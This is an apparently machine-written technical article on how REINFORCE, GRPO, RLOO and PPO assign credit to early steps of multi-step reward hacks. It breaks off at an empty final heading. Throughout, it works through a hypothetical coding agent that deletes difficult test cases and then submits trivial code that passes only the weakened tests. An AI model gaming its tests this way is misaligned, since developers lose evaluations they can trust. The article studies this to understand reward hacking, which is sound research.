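# Critic-free reinforcement learning for language models and the credit given to early steps of a reward hack

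## Terminal rewards, advantages and an example of a two-part hack

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and an update makes the actions behind good results more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Usually the score arrives only once, after the model has finished, and by then the model has chosen a great many tokens, the word fragments from which it builds its text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a length of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more for a solution to a hard competition problem, and 100,000 to 500,000 or more for a task that involves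 tools.

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing one final score among all those choices. REINFORCE and two of its descendants, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), give every token of an attempt the same weight. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the score from each point onward, and uses these predictions to give each token its own weight. VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with averages over freshly sampled continuations.

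The choice between them matters for safety because a model can earn a high score in ways its developers never wanted. Some of these ways require an early move that earns no reward by itself but allows a later move to earn it. Whether training strengthens the early move depends on the credit it receives.

### From text to episodes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state $s_t$, the next token is the action $a_t$, and the model is the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which gives the probability of each action in a given state and has adjustable parameters $\theta$. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses this setup, with a reward of zero at every token before the last. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, is an episode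 or rollout, and the single score $R$ at its end is a terminal reward.

An agent is a model that can run commands, edit files or browse the web. During an episode, its text alternates with replies from the environment, such as file contents and error messages. These replies become part of the state, but they are not actions, because the policy did not choose them. The state also includes things outside the text, such as files on a disk, which the model only partly observes. Zhang reports that agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode in one setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

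The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from time $t$ to the end. Textbooks shrink distant rewards by a discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that language model training usually omits the discount because the unit of interest is the whole response. With no discount and a single terminal reward $R$, the return is $R$ at every token.

Returns record what happened in one attempt. To judge a choice one also needs to know what would happen on average, and three definitions serve this purpose:

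$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The value $V(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onward under the current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state, so advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices. All three quantities depend on the policy and change as it is trained.

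### The REINFORCE update

Training should raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $\tau$ runs over possible episodes and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of each. Nobody can list all the episodes, so the gradient of $J$ (the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest) has to come from samples. The identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$ makes this possible:

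$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is a product: the chance of the prompt, the policy's probability for each token, and the environment's probability for each reply. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The others drop out, which leaves

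$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

In practice, one samples some episodes, computes the bracketed expression for each, and moves the parameters a small step along the average. Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes one sampled token more likely, and $R$ sets how far to move in that direction. The procedure doesn't require a model of the environment or an explanation of why the episode succeeded.

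This is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, published together with a further ingredient, the baseline. A baseline $b$ is a number that one subtracts from the reward, so that the weight becomes $R - b$. If rewards are all 0 or 1, the raw update can only push sampled tokens up. With a baseline, an episode that falls short of expectations pushes its tokens down. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the action, because

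$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A baseline does change how much individual updates vary around that average. Lambert observes that this variance tends to be higher when rewards are sparse, because the samples are then almost all zeros or ones.

In this update, a token's credit is just the number that multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The update makes the token more likely in that state if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. Under REINFORCE with one baseline per prompt, every token of the episode has the same credit, $R - b$. Williams described the version for whole episodes as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and gave this as the reason it learned so slowly in early simulations. Lambert adds that many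 implementations for language models treat the entire response as a single action. This gives the same update, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Outside the update, people use "credit" more loosely to mean an action's contribution to the result. Zhang defines this precisely as the difference between the expected reward after the actual action and after a reference action, with everything before it the same. The reference has to be stated because the amount of credit depends on it. The advantage is the special case in which the reference is a fresh sample from the policy.

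### Hacks that need more than one step

A reward hack is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the intended task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as a system getting its reward in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it. The paper divides hacks into two kinds. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user or a program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs from a list. In a multi-step hack, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the return.

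Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the policy receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could use afterwards. An agent that edits a test file, sees the confirmation and then writes code has taken two steps. A model that plans and executes the same hack inside one uninterrupted response has taken one step, even though a training algorithm may treat that response as thousands of separate actions. The distinction matters for oversight because an early step can damage the evaluation that a later step will face.

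The early move is the setup and the later one is the exploit. The setup earns no immediate reward, so any credit it gets has to come from what follows, which depends on how the policy tends to act later.

### A coding agent that weakens its tests

Suppose an agent has to repair a program. Its only reward comes at the end of the episode and is 1 if the test suite passes and 0 if not. Early in the episode, the agent performs the setup with probability 0.1, which means it weakens the tests, say by deleting the difficult cases. After the setup, it uses the exploit with probability 0.5, which means it submits trivial code that passes only because the tests are weak, and it earns 1. On every other path, it makes an honest attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.2.

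The numbers are invented, and one is unrealistic. Weak tests would also help an honest attempt pass, but here its chance stays at 0.2 so that the setup is useless on its own, as the definition of a multi-step hack requires. The exploit is impossible without the setup. Honest work can also earn a reward of 1, so both moves are necessary for the hack's certain reward but not for reward in general. The closest published counterpart is an environment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model writes tests and then code to satisfy them, although the test-writing step there has its own reward.

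In practice, each move would span many tokens. Treating it as one choice loses little, since its log-probability is the sum of those tokens' log-probabilities. The starting probability of 0.1 matters more, because REINFORCE and related methods learn from episodes that the current policy generates, and a move that the policy never samples can receive no credit. Language models learn many behaviors in pretraining, so it is reasonable to suppose that some of them already weaken a test occasionally before reinforcement learning begins.

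The values follow by working backwards from the end:

- after the setup, $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$;
- without the setup, 0.2;
- at the start, $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.24$.

The true advantage of each move is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it. The setup has $0.6 - 0.24 = +0.36$, and leaving the tests alone has $0.2 - 0.24 = -0.04$. Once the setup is in place, the exploit has $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$, and an honest attempt has $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. So the setup has almost as large an advantage as the exploit, although no reward follows it directly. Even an algorithm that estimated these advantages perfectly would strengthen both moves, because the reward itself is faulty.

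If $p$ is the probability of the setup and $q$ is the probability of the exploit after it, the setup's advantage is $(1-p) \times 0.8q$. If the agent never exploits weak tests, $q$ is zero and so is the advantage. The advantage grows as the exploit becomes more likely, but shrinks as the setup does. Once the agent weakens the tests in 90% of episodes, the value at the start has risen to 0.56 and the setup's advantage has fallen to 0.04. Compared with leaving the tests alone, another reference that Zhang's definition allows, the setup is still worth 0.4, as it was before. Its advantage has shrunk because the policy's average now includes the hack.

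### One episode, the average, and the noise

Debates about which algorithm favours setups tend to mix three questions: how much credit the setup gets from one sampled episode, how much it gets on average, and how noisy that credit is. The example can separate them, using REINFORCE with the value at the start, 0.24, as its baseline $b$. For a two-way choice, Williams derived a simple form of the update, in which the log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) change by $\alpha (R-b)(y-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $y$ is 1 if the agent made the move and 0 if it did not. The last column of the table gives this change for $\alpha = 1$. A real model's parameters affect many choices at once, so the rule captures only one of several effects.

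| Path | Probability | Reward | Credit to every choice, $R - 0.24$ | Change in the log-odds of the setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, then exploit | 0.05 | 1 | +0.76 | +0.684 |
| Setup, then honest success | 0.01 | 1 | +0.76 | +0.684 |
| Setup, then honest failure | 0.04 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.216 |
| No setup, honest success | 0.18 | 1 | +0.76 | −0.076 |
| No setup, honest failure | 0.72 | 0 | −0.24 | +0.024 |

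In a single episode, the setup gets either +0.76 or −0.24, never its true advantage of +0.36. It gets +0.76 whether the weakened tests produced the reward or the agent solved the task honestly after the setup, as it does in one in six of the successful episodes that contain a setup. Episodes without a setup also change the setup's probability. An honest failure makes the agent less likely to leave the tests alone, and so slightly more likely to perform the setup. At this stage of training, honest failures are 72% of all episodes.

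The setup leads to reward 60% of the time, so its average credit over many episodes is $0.6 \times 0.76 - 0.4 \times 0.24 = 0.36$, which is exactly its advantage. The setup can therefore get too much credit in one episode but still get the right amount on average over the training run. The average matches the advantage because the credit is computed from observed rewards and a baseline that ignores the action. If an estimator replaces part of the observed reward with a prediction, errors in that prediction can bias the average.

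The updates are also noisy. The average change in the log-odds is +0.036 per episode, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so it takes roughly 23 episodes for the standard error of the mean to become as small as the mean. Without a baseline, it takes 38. Weighting each choice by its true advantage would reduce the number to 7, and the remaining noise would come from the rarity of the setup. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the prompt's expected reward as the baseline that minimises variance, but this is better treated as a rule of thumb. For the setup choice alone, a baseline of 0.56 works better than the expected reward of 0.24 and reduces the number of episodes to 16, because the rare setup episodes produce the largest updates and their average reward is 0.6.

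Noise can change the outcome of learning as well as delay it. Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points in a direction of increasing expected reward, but warned that this does not determine where learning ends up. He cited a simple two-action algorithm of this family, with a baseline of zero, which always converges to a single action and has some chance of converging to the worse one. In the coding example, leaving the tests alone is the action that earns less reward. A run might therefore stop producing the setup through bad luck before the setup's advantage had any effect, and two runs with the same average credit could end with different behavior.

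There are five broad positions on how the choice of training scheme affects a setup. One is that critic-free training is more dangerous, because every step of a successful hack, including the setup, receives the full positive credit. A second, opposing view is that shared advantages still separate useful tokens from useless ones over many episodes, since useless tokens appear in failures as well as successes. A third is that PPO carries the greater risk, because an accurate critic raises its prediction as soon as the tests are weak and so credits the setup more precisely. A fourth is that, if precision matters most, sampling continuations from just before and just after a step, as VinePPO does, should measure the setup's value more reliably than a learned critic can. Farquhar and colleagues focus on whether a reward late in the episode can count towards an early step at all, rather than on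 the estimator.

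## The case that critic-free training rewards every step of a successful episode

Suppose the coding agent deletes the difficult tests, submits trivial code and earns a reward of 1. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO then weight every token of that episode by the same positive number. Without a discount, the steps that deleted the tests get full credit even though they came perhaps thousands of tokens before the reward. If a method relies on a critic's predictions to credit those steps, the critic must first learn that weak tests lead to reward, and early in training it has few such episodes to learn from. A shared advantage needs no such prediction, so a single success reinforces every step that led to it. On this view, critic-free training carries a greater risk of reinforcing hacks that need preparation.

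Some researchers consider the same property a strength. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, propose a version of PPO in which, after a correct answer, "every step in that chain is reinforced equally". Their critic predicts only the chance of success on the prompt, and the whole response shares the resulting advantage. On five mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 45.0 before training, 48.1 after SPPO, 47.1 after GRPO and 44.1 after standard PPO. A model with 7 billion parameters started at 52.5 and reached 58.1, 57.4 and 56.4 respectively. Since SPPO has a critic, the argument is for sharing one advantage across the response, which critic-free methods do by construction and other methods can adopt.

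### How RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO compute the shared number

All three methods sample a group of $G$ episodes from one prompt and compare the rewards within the group. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied RLOO to language models, using an estimator that Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It subtracts from each reward the average of the other rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

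*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right":

$$A_i^{\text{Dr}} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

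These baselines all estimate the expected reward at the start of the episode. In the coding example this is 0.24, and an average over seven other episodes estimates it with a standard error of 0.16. None of them estimates the value of a later state, such as the value of 0.6 once the tests are weak. In PPO, the critic estimates these values. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic: it is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

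RLOO's baseline differs only slightly from the group mean. Lambert explains that leaving out an episode's own reward makes the baseline independent of the action being evaluated, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. The group mean includes that reward, but this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor. Liu and colleagues show that $\frac{G}{G-1} A_i^{\text{Dr}} = A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$, so a slightly larger learning rate makes the group-mean method equivalent to RLOO. Changing the learning rate can't offset GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which differs from prompt to prompt.

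### The uniform-credit theorem

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state as a theorem that every token in an episode receives the same advantage. The theorem assumes that the reward comes only at the end of the episode and is not discounted, so the return from any position $t$ in episode $i$ is $R_i$. The algorithm computes the baseline once from the group's rewards and uses it at every position. The advantage at every position is therefore $R_i$ minus the group mean.

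The proof is short because the definitions do most of the work. It covers the mean-only advantage, but dividing by the group's standard deviation changes nothing, since this too is one number for the whole episode. The update for a group then takes the form

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \psi_i, \qquad \psi_i = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $\psi_i$ is the direction that makes the whole of episode $i$ more likely. Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO compares episodes with one another and makes no comparison between the tokens of one episode.

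Mishra and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO is biased in tasks with several turns, because it subtracts the value of the starting state instead of the value of the current state. With a terminal reward, the error at a state $s$ is $V(s) - V(s_0)$. In the coding example, the exploit gets an estimated advantage of $1 - 0.24 = 0.76$ when its true advantage is 0.4, an excess of 0.36. But an honest attempt from the same state gets the same excess, with an average estimate of −0.04 when its true advantage is −0.4. An offset that does not depend on the action drops out of the average update, as a baseline does, though it makes the update noisier. The theorem about uniform credit is sound, but this extension does not show that the average gradient is wrong when all the reward comes at the end.

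In the same paper, Mishra and colleagues measured the rank of the gradient, which is the number of independent directions among the episodes' contributions to it. They trained Nemotron-4B, an NVIDIA language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 episodes and three random seeds. Every 50 steps, they stacked the episodes' gradient contributions for selected layers into a matrix with one row per episode. They computed the matrix's effective rank, $(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, from its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The effective rank stayed near 2 for all three group sizes, and the largest direction alone accounted for between half and four fifths of the total. They infer that larger groups refine the update without adding new directions to it, although the model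 did learn faster with larger groups.

This finding is weaker than the abstract suggests. A group of two has only two rows, so its rank cannot exceed 2, and only the group of eight could have given a very surprising result. The abstract presents the rank of 2 as a formal consequence of the advantages summing to zero, but the body of the paper only hypothesizes that episodes from one prompt resemble each other and so have similar directions $\psi_i$. Unequal advantages may also contribute to the low rank. If one episode in eight succeeds, its advantage is seven times as large as each of the others, and even eight perpendicular directions of equal length would then have an effective rank of only 3.5. The experiment also didn't include a method with token-level advantages, which would have produced one row per episode as well. The experiment measures how much whole episodes differ from one another,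 but the dispute about setups concerns tokens within a single episode.

### One success in a group of eight

Suppose eight attempts at one prompt produce a single reward of 1 and seven rewards of 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The three formulas give these advantages:

| Method | Every token of the winner | Every token of each loser |
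|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| RLOO | +1 | −0.14 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.875 | −0.125 |

The calculation above divides by $G$ when computing the standard deviation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and changes GRPO's figures slightly, to +2.47 and −0.35.

In every row of the table, the winner's weight is seven times the loser's, so for this one group the three updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. GRPO gives a lucky hack almost three times the weight that RLOO does, but this doesn't prove that it reinforces the hack almost three times as strongly. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that AdamW, the usual optimiser, largely cancels any constant factor on the rewards, because it divides each update by a running measure of the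 gradient's size. Their result requires that the objective has no penalty for drifting from a reference model, and that a small stabilising constant in the optimiser is negligible.

Scaling does matter when several prompts contribute to the same training run. If $k$ of the $G$ episodes succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives the GRPO advantages that follow:

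$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

A lone success therefore gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which grows with the size of the group. It is 2.65 for eight episodes and 7.94 for 64. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question, but its scores came from a reward model and so were not simply 0 or 1. Under RLOO a lone success gets exactly 1 whatever the group's size, and under Dr. GRPO it gets slightly less than 1.

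### Prompts on which only the hack succeeds

The case against GRPO is strongest on tasks that are too hard to solve honestly. In a version of the coding example where honest attempts never pass and the other numbers are unchanged, the agent succeeds only by weakening the tests and then exploiting them, which happens in 5% of episodes. About 66% of groups of eight contain no success, so all their advantages are zero and they have no effect on the policy. Another 28% contain exactly one success. GRPO gives all of that episode's tokens an advantage of +2.65, including the ones that weaken the tests, and the group has no honest success to compete with it.

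When four of eight honest attempts at a moderately difficult prompt succeed, each success gets +1 under GRPO and +0.5 under Dr. GRPO. A token in the hacked episode therefore has 2.65 times the weight of a token in an honest success under GRPO, and 1.75 times under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all episodes fail or nearly all succeed, an effect Liu and colleagues call the difficulty bias.

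The comparison looks less dramatic for whole groups, because the moderate prompt has four winners. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* writes the GRPO update for a group as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{S}_1 - \bar{S}_0\big),$$

where $\bar{S}_1$ and $\bar{S}_0$ are the average gradient directions of the successes and the failures. The factor in front is just the group's standard deviation, a point that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make the centre of their analysis. It is 0.33 for the hack-only group and 0.5 for the moderate one. Under Dr. GRPO the factor is the square of the standard deviation, so the values are 0.11 and 0.25. The hack-only prompt has less influence than the moderate one under both methods, but GRPO raises its relative influence from 44% to 66%.

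When only one episode succeeds, $\bar{S}_1$ is an average over that episode alone, so everything peculiar to it enters the update at full weight. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* uses this to explain why updates from rare successes are noisy. On a hack-only prompt, though, the setup is not peculiar to one successful episode, because every successful episode contains it.

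Clipping may do little to contain the damage. GRPO takes clipping from PPO. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion since the episodes were sampled, the objective offers no further gain for moving it in the same direction. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so no probability had moved yet and there was nothing to clip. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their own PPO runs, and that training went about as well without it. Fontana and colleagues add that AdamW's momentum keeps moving the parameters after clipping has removed the gradient. For typical settings, they calculate that the next step can still be about 92% as large as the last.

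Evidence is mixed on whether the scaling helps or harms ordinary training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested it on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The scaling cut average accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but raised it slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, for a 3-billion-parameter model. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that the scaling improved sample efficiency on a maze task for all three methods it compared. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps and reported final accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 under Dr. GRPO, against 0.526 for the standard method, a gap no larger than the difference between random seeds. These results measure accuracy on the intended task, so they don't show how the scaling affects hacking.

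Agents may be more sensitive to dividing by the standard deviation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that in long tasks with rare successes, this division was enough by itself to make harmless training collapse. This happened when small additional rewards for intermediate behavior supplied most of the variation within a group. For example, if eight episodes all fail and one of them collects a bonus of 0.01, GRPO gives that episode an advantage of +2.65, while Dr. GRPO gives it less than 0.01. This cannot happen when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. In a task that gives such bonuses, setup steps that happened to collect one could receive as much credit as a full success before the agent had ever found the exploit.

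### Division by episode length

The original GRPO objective also divides by the number of tokens in each episode, $|o_i|$, so a token's weight is $A_i/|o_i|$. A 50-token setup makes up 5% of the total weight of a 1,000-token episode and 0.5% of a 10,000-token one. Its tokens still count as much as any others in the same episode, but every token counts for less in a longer episode. In agent tasks that run to 100,000 tokens or more, this would seem to protect against brief setups.

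The protection fails if the hack is quicker than honest work, as one would expect when the exploit is a few lines of trivial code. Return to the original coding example and suppose that hacked episodes take 2,000 tokens and all others 10,000. Each token of a hacked episode then counts five times as much as a token elsewhere. If every episode were 10,000 tokens long, the setup's average credit would be 0.36. With the shorter hack, and in the same units, it becomes

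$$0.5 \times 5 \times 0.76 + 0.1 \times 0.76 - 0.4 \times 0.24 = 1.88.$$

Most of the increase comes from the short successes. The long failures that sometimes follow a setup have relatively little power to offset them.

This is an example of what Liu and colleagues call the length bias. Dividing by response length favours short responses when they are correct and long responses when they are incorrect, because a long incorrect response has its penalty spread over more tokens. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model, on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO, which replaces the length with a constant, reduced this growth and made incorrect responses substantially shorter. The comparison changed both normalisations at once, so the result cannot be attributed to the length term alone.

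The length bias is not specific to critic-free training. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. A developer who switched from GRPO to one of these would add a critic but still have the bias. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another option, dividing by the total length of all responses in the group. Every token in the group then has the same factor, as it does with a constant divisor, so the tokens of a brief hack no longer get extra weight.

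### Tokens that open many episodes

A setup early in an episode may belong to an opening that several episodes in the group share. Fontana and colleagues analyse this situation for ten related methods, including GRPO and Dr. GRPO. When several episodes begin with identical tokens, those tokens have identical gradients, so their contributions simply add up. The total weight on a shared opening is

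$$W = \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i A_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of episodes that share it, $A_i$ is the reward minus the group mean, and $\omega_i$ collects all the other factors that a method applies, such as division by length or by the standard deviation.

Even within one update, an opening does not always get the winner's full credit. With equal $\omega_i$, it gets the full positive amount if only the winner has it, but no update if every episode has it, because the advantages sum to zero. In the group of eight with one success, an opening shared by the winner and two of the losers would get $2.65 - 2 \times 0.38 = 1.89$ under GRPO if all episodes were equally long.

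Unequal weights break the cancellation. Suppose all eight episodes open with the same setup, the winner is 1,000 tokens long and each loser is 10,000. Division by length gives the opening a net weight of $2.65/1{,}000 - 7 \times 0.38/10{,}000 \approx +0.0024$ per token. If the lengths are swapped, the net weight is −0.0024. The rewards contain no evidence about the opening in either case, since every episode has it. This result is derived mathematically, and Fontana and colleagues do not measure how large the effect is in practice. The result also requires the openings to match token for token, so two agents that delete the same tests with differently worded commands share an opening only up to the first difference.

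### The same number for filler

An obvious weakness in the argument that critic-free training is dangerous is that the agent's opening pleasantries, code comments and closing brackets get the same +2.65 as the setup. Mishra and colleagues point out that in reasoning, if one correct step in the middle produced the success, the irrelevant preamble gets as much reinforcement as that step. A large credit for the setup in one successful episode is therefore not evidence that training favors it over other steps, only that the method still credits moves that come early or earn no reward by themselves.

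Steps that receive equal credit can still change by different amounts. In Williams's rule for a two-way choice, with a learning rate of 1, the log-odds of the chosen action change by its credit times $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability it had. With a credit of 2.65, a setup that had a probability of 0.1 moves by 2.38, while a filler word with a probability of 0.99 moves by 0.03. Ahmadian and colleagues observe that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so a large share of an episode probably consists of near-certain tokens. A successful hack therefore changes the agent's behavior mainly at the steps where the agent did something unusual, including the setup.

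That makes the worry more plausible than it would be if credit were spread thinly over thousands of words, but the objection remains, because the rule sets the size of the push by how rare a choice was, regardless of whether it helped. If the agent also gave a file an odd name that it picks one time in ten, the name gets the same push of 2.38 as the setup. Training can separate the two only through episodes that contain one without the other.

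## The case that shared advantages still separate useful tokens from useless ones

An agent that gives a file an odd name one time in ten does so in failed episodes as well as successful ones. If the name has no effect on the tests, the failures lower its probability about as much as the successes raise it. The hack's setup becomes more likely overall, because 60% of the episodes that contain it end in reward, compared with 20% of the rest. On this view, a shared advantage moves each token's probability in the right direction over many episodes, even though it is wrong for almost every token in any one of them. "Useful" here means useful for earning the reward, and the setup is useful in that sense, so the argument is no reassurance about hacking.

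### Why the average update is correct

Take any state $s$ that an episode passes through, and average over everything that can follow it. The policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the average terminal reward after that action is $Q(s,a)$. With a baseline $b$, the expected update at this state is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big|\, s\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

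Now write $Q(s,a) - b$ as $A(s,a) + (V(s) - b)$. The second part is the same for every action, so it drops out of the sum for the reason that any baseline does. What remains is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

which is the update that the true advantages would give. The same holds at every state, and therefore for the whole episode.

The proof requires only that $b$ does not depend on the actions it is used to evaluate. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) proves that any baseline fixed before the episode begins works, even with a single episode per prompt. Han and Hu (2026) confirm in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that RLOO's leave-one-out baseline also qualifies.

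*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks where each token has its own reward that nobody can measure. If the final score is the sum of these hidden rewards, discounted or not, that score alone still gives an unbiased gradient. Rewards earned before a token depend only on the text so far, so they act as one more baseline. The theorem does not show that response-level rewards are all you need, because an unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. He and colleagues conjecture that PPO's baseline reduces the noise better.

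For the setup in the coding example, the proof comes down to one line. Williams's rule for a two-way choice gives an expected change in the logit (another name for the log-odds) of

$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times (0.6 - b) - 0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.2 - b) = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.036.$$

The baseline cancels, so the answer is 0.036 whether $b$ is 0, 0.24 or 0.9. The average reward is 0.24 with or without the odd file name, so the expected change for the file name is zero.

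With a baseline of 0.24, the change in the file name's logit averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.13 per episode, not much less than the setup's 0.17. Over a batch of 100 episodes, the average change is 0.036 ± 0.017 for the setup and 0 ± 0.013 for the name. In most batches of that size, the setup's logit would increase more than the name's. But a long episode contains many arbitrary choices, and among a thousand independent ones as rare as the file name, two or three would by chance increase more than the setup does on average. With a batch of 1,000 episodes, this would be very unlikely.

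*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this noise by splitting a token's credit into its own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens. The second part can be much larger than the first in a long episode, and a filler token's credit consists entirely of it. It also doesn't average out within the episode because, as *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) observes, the advantages of an episode's tokens tend to share a sign, positive if the episode succeeded and negative if it failed. An episode of ten thousand tokens therefore provides only one piece of evidence about whether it went well.

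### A wrong advantage does not imply a biased gradient

The same algebra settles the rest of the dispute over whether GRPO is biased in episodes with several turns. The offset of 0.36 at the exploit's state, which drops out of the average update, is only part of the error that Mishra and colleagues derive. Their full formula for turn $h$ is

$$\text{Bias}_h = \sum_{h'<h} r_{h'} + V(s_h) - V(s_0).$$

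When the environment also gives rewards during the episode, GRPO credits each action with the total, including rewards that arrived before the action. Mishra and colleagues point out that this sum of earlier rewards can grow with every turn.

The formula correctly describes the advantage at one state, but the past rewards do not depend on the action taken at turn $h$. Suppose the coding agent had already earned 0.3 when it reached the choice between the exploit and an honest attempt. Both options would get 0.3 more credit, so the expected change in the exploit's logit would still be $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.2$. Mishra and colleagues prove earlier in the same paper that a baseline depending on the state adds no bias to the gradient.

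They also say that GRPO is exact for a single response and goes wrong only over several turns. But the value also changes from token to token within a single response, so the mismatch exists from the second token onward. The mismatch is harmless on average in both settings.

The offset does slow learning. At the exploit's state, a baseline of 0.24 gives the update a standard deviation of 0.23 per visit, while the correct value of 0.6 would give 0.14. Learning with the wrong baseline therefore takes about 2.6 times as many visits to reach the same precision. Past rewards that vary between episodes would add more noise. Long agent tasks may well be hard for GRPO because of this variance.

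### Departures that do bias the update

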